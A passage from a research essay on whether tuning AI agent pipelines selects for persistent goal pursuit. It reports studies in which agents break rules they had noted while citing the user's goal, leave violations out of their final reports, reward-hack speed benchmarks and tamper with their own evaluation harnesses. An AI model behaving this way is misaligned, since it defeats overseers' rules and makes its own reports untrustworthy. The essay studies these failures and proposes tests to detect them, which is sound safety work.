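Part of the theorem fits an outer loop well, because the company can point the same search at closed tickets, sales or customer ratings by changing the score. Turner and Tadepalli also treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the resulting policy. This matches a search that runs during development and produces a finished pipeline.

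A process is retargetable only if it can find the options. DQN, an early game-playing algorithm, never learned to leave the first room of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, so changing its reward could not have sent it to another room. Similarly, a proposer too weak to build a working memory can't be retargeted toward pipelines that need one. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, so a company can't assume that a harmless result with this year's proposer will hold for the next one.

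Other assumptions of the theorem fit badly. It counts rearranged scores, including some that no company would use, such as one that rewards unsolved tickets. The company maximizes a single score, and the theorem gives no probability that this score favours notes. A charge for stored fields weakens the argument further, because it lowers the value of only the endings that need notes. Rearranging the values would move the charge to the endings without notes, and the company would never adopt that score.

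The results for quantilizers and best-of-$k$ also assume uniform draws over outcomes. A real proposer draws very unevenly, and a base built from changes engineers made by hand would probably lean toward bounded designs. Clearing all state between tickets has a more definite effect because it puts the 12 endings that need notes out of reach, leaving no larger set for the search to favour. The theorem therefore supports limits on what a pipeline can reach more than it supports softer selection from an untrusted base.

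It also uses "power" in a thin sense. Pac-Man seeks power by staying alive, and the theorem doesn't require him to want anything. Turner and Tadepalli label the further claim, that trained agents come to optimize goals of their own, as speculation. Learned goals can differ from rewarded ones, though. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which examines why sceptics doubt that AI systems will pursue goals in catastrophic ways, cites an agent that learned to open chests with keys and also developed the goal of collecting keys.

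AI systems may be able to cause serious harm without internal goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* sketches two futures, and in one of them thousands of narrow systems compete for people's money and attention, as Facebook's engagement-maximizing software already does, and become difficult or impossible to remove. Turner calls this scenario implausibly specific, but it resembles a tuned support pipeline more than a single scheming planner does.

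### Why short tasks may reward only competence

The opposing argument is that selection on short, closed tasks should favour pipelines that are simply good at the task. The search scores each task separately and the pipeline starts afresh on the next one, so anything it does to prepare for later tasks uses tokens without raising its score.

Whether the search selects for a customer memory can depend on how the company samples its tickets. If the 200 search tickets come from 200 different customers, notes about past customers close no additional tickets, so the score ties and the search keeps the incumbent. If they come from 160 customers, 40 of the tickets are repeat visits. If the notes keep 10 of those from reopening, the score rises by 5 points, and the search will probably adopt the notes.

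*The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) describes current models as treating each turn as a fresh problem and taking their objective from the latest prompt. If that is right, any aim that carries over from one ticket to the next has to be stored in the harness, where a reviewer can look for it.

But benchmarks no longer consist only of short, closed tasks. *Work Agents* (2026) distinguishes work that ends on delivery from work in which an agent stays responsible as events unfold. Its examples include E-Commerce Bench, which simulates a year of business decisions, and VibeLifeBench, which simulates weeks of personal assistance. A search on such tasks would reward planning and stored state because the work requires them. The harder problem is distinguishing useful persistence from persistence that outlasts the request.

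Persistence can also help an agent within a single task. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models office assignments that they could finish only by breaking a rule, for example by making a payment that still lacked a second signature. The rule appeared in either the user's instruction or an internal document. In half of the runs with rules, the harness encouraged persistence by telling the agent "don't stop until it's fully done" and sending it back to work up to six times if it stopped early.

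| Where the rule stood | Violations without persistence | Violations with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7 percent | 8.5 percent |
| In an internal document | 32.2 percent | 43.6 percent |

The agents rarely overlooked the rule. In a sample of document-rule violations with persistence, 89 percent of the agents had written the rule down before breaking it. They usually justified overriding a rule by citing the user's goal.

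These researchers added the persistence instruction by hand, so the study doesn't show that a search would discover it. But a search that scored only whether assignments were finished would tend to keep the instruction, because these tasks can be finished only by committing a violation. Persistence raised the median number of model calls per run from 18 to 40, but a rule limiting token use might not exclude it. If the score rose by 11.4 points, as document-rule violations did, RRSI's office-work settings would allow token use to grow more than fivefold. The instruction is a single sentence, so even a search restricted to prompts could write it.

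### What self-modifying agents have shown

Agents that rewrite their own harnesses carry habits from one task into others. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) let personal assistants revise their instructions, memory procedures or tools during ordinary tasks, then froze each assistant and tested it on new tasks alongside an unchanged copy.

For all but one combination of model and type of change, the revised assistants completed more of the new tasks than their unrevised counterparts. They also broke safety rules that their counterparts followed, even though every test task could be completed without breaking them. In one example, an assistant learned a rule that helped with an earlier task and later gave away access information that the recipient didn't need.

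The failure rates are weak evidence of how common this is, because the team's software rewrote the tasks in search of cases where the revised assistant failed and its twin didn't, and a language model judged the results. The study shows that a useful change can cause harm in a setting where it doesn't belong, but it doesn't show goal pursuit, since the misplaced habits served no continuing outcome.

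*AIDE²*, described by Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), is closer to a harness search. It uses one research agent to rewrite the code of another. The inner agent improves a program against a public score within a fixed budget. The outer loop grades the resulting program on private data that the inner agent never sees, and keeps a rewrite only if the private grade rises. In an eight-day run, it tried 99 rewrites and kept seven.

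The researchers then looked for reward hacking when the agent wrote faster code for graphics processors, a kind of task that the search had not used. The agent could see how fast its code ran in isolation, and the researchers checked how much of the speedup remained inside a real training program. They counted a result as a hack if the isolated test showed a speedup above 2 percent and either the code crashed or less than half of the speedup remained.

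| Agent | Reward hacking on 38 held-out pairs of code and training program |
|---|---|
| Initial agent | 55 percent |
| Version kept at step 47 | 39 percent |
| Final version, kept at step 85 | 32 percent |
| Agent that engineers developed over two years | 39 percent |

So selecting on outcomes doesn't always increase exploitation, even though nothing in the grade measured hacking on these tasks. Separating the two scores may explain this, since a rewrite that only inflated the public score would not improve the private grade. But the comparison doesn't include a search where both loops use the same score, so this explanation is untested.

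Srikanth and colleagues also can't say which rewrites lowered the rate. One may have been an instruction, added to every code-writing prompt, saying that hidden data would decide the score and that the model should prefer robust solutions. The code may also have crashed less often, since a crash counts as a hack even when an honest mistake causes it. The rates come from one lineage, and the fall from 55 to 32 percent is a difference of nine pairs. If the 38 pairs were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about 3 percent of the time, but they share three training programs, so the evidence is weaker than that. The final version's lead over the human-built agent is only three pairs.

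After the rewrites, the final agent chooses among five strategies based on their past results and stores recurring errors when its code fails often. This is planning and state tracking, but it all serves the assigned task. The agent also replaced the full history in its prompts with short summaries, which cut the prompts' length by a factor of 7 to about 50. Under a fixed budget, the search favoured structure that helped with the assigned task and dropped bulky state, much as the opposing case predicts.

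The researchers did not measure whether the agents pursued goals beyond the task, so none of this rules that out. They found the evolved agents hard to interpret and could not tell which parts drive performance and which are leftovers. One addition repaired a scoring script that crashed whenever a single test failed. The repair was harmless, but it shows that an agent's code could alter the agent's own evaluation. Shah and Kathrotia's read-only storage would prevent such changes.

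Self-improving agents also make less benign changes. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used a language model to flag changes in the released records of five systems that compromised how results were produced, measured, recorded or reused. The model flagged at least one such change in 18.3 to 84.6 percent of iterations, depending on the system, and some flagged changes from early iterations remained in the final best agents. These rates are rough estimates, because in a test with planted examples the model found 74.9 percent of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of harmless edits.

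### Why the usual checks miss goal pursuit

Tampering and goal pursuit are different faults, and finding one is little evidence of the other. A search can keep an edit that corrupts a score even when no part of the pipeline is pursuing a goal. Conversely, an audit for tampering would pass the customer memory, because it leaves the grader alone and breaks no rule about records.

The gain passes an overfitting test, because a pipeline that steers this month's customers will steer next month's too. It may also pass an exploit check. If the pipeline stores which customers give up easily and which product each one owns, staff may honestly judge that it solves more problems.

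The deeper difficulty is that ordinary tests run the pipeline under the same conditions in which the search selected it. One pipeline may close tickets because each module follows a fixed routine, and another because its modules adjust to whatever keeps tickets closed. The two can behave identically as long as the goal stays the same and no ticket ends unexpectedly. A test for goal pursuit has to change those conditions and check which behavior continues.

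### Tests that would find it

Four tests would suit the support pipeline. Each has an innocent explanation that the company has to rule out.

| Test | What the company does | Sign of pursuit | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the goal | Announces a recall and asks affected customers to reopen their tickets | The pipeline still discourages reopening | An outdated line in a prompt |
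| End the task | Withdraws a ticket halfway through | Messages or new notes continue | Steps that were already in the queue |
| Remove the memory | Clears one store at a time | Fewer returning customers' tickets stay closed, while staff see no change in solved problems | The store held facts that speed up replies |
| Count unrequested actions | Compares the logs with those of the first version | More credits, contacts or stored fields per ticket | The new version handles more kinds of request |

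*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) offers a precedent for changing the goal. Its agents first worked to reduce emissions and were then told to maximize profit. Most of the models identified the new goal, but many failed to adhere to it. So the company should record what the pipeline does, since a pipeline may state the new goal correctly without pursuing it. It also needs the same measurement from the untuned pipeline, because some drift comes from the underlying model rather than the search.

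"Memory" is too broad a label for the third test. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) distinguishes several things that can persist, including conversation, paused tasks, records of past encounters, learned procedures, changes to the outside world, and credentials. Clearing the customer notes alone would not reveal a pipeline that steers later tickets through a credit it has already promised or an account permission it still holds. If clearing a store has no effect, the company can delete it, so the test is useful even when nothing is wrong.

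*Unfinished-Bench* has a matched design that would suit all four tests. It ran the same assignments with and without persistence, and it also included assignments in which the doubtful action was permitted. Code scored violations from tool logs and the state of the server. Final reports often failed to disclose the violation, so a company shouldn't rely on the pipeline's own account. One small model often used no tools, so some of its clean results reflected a failure to do the work. Likewise, a pipeline at the support company that ignored every ticket would pass a test that only counted unwanted actions.

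The company should compare each tuned version with the first one on the same test tickets. Suppose the first version still discourages reopening after 5 percent of recall notices and the tuned one after 10 percent. Detecting that difference would take about 430 tickets per version if the two sets of results are independent. Much smaller tests would detect only a large change.

Recent measures of goal-directedness could add detail. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully a model uses its relevant abilities toward a given goal, so that a model doesn't seem less goal-directed just because it is less capable. It also describes tests of human persistence that ask people to form words from sets of letters, some of which can't form any. The company could similarly give the pipeline tickets that nobody can solve and count the steps it takes before passing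 each one to a person.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares an agent's behaviour in a grid world with a candidate goal and probes the agent's internal representations. In a pipeline, part of any goal would probably lie in the prompts and stored notes, so probing the model alone could miss that part.

Both papers study how well an agent pursues a goal, but the concern about pipelines is that they will pursue a goal that outlasts the request or that nobody set. Neither SEABench nor the AIDE² study tested for that after an outcome search. A useful experiment would run two searches with the same proposer and budget, one on tickets from unrelated customers with all state cleared, the other on linked tickets with memory kept. Researchers could apply the four tests to every version each search adopts. If only the second search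 shows rising pursuit, clearing state prevents the increase. If neither does, the sceptics are probably right about searches of that length with that proposer.

Even a clean result would apply only to the model tested. In *Unfinished-Bench*, with persistence added and the same harness for every model, the rate of document-rule violations ranged from 1.0 percent for GLM 5.3 to 89.7 percent for gpt-oss-120b. A company that replaces the model inside an approved pipeline therefore has to run the tests again.
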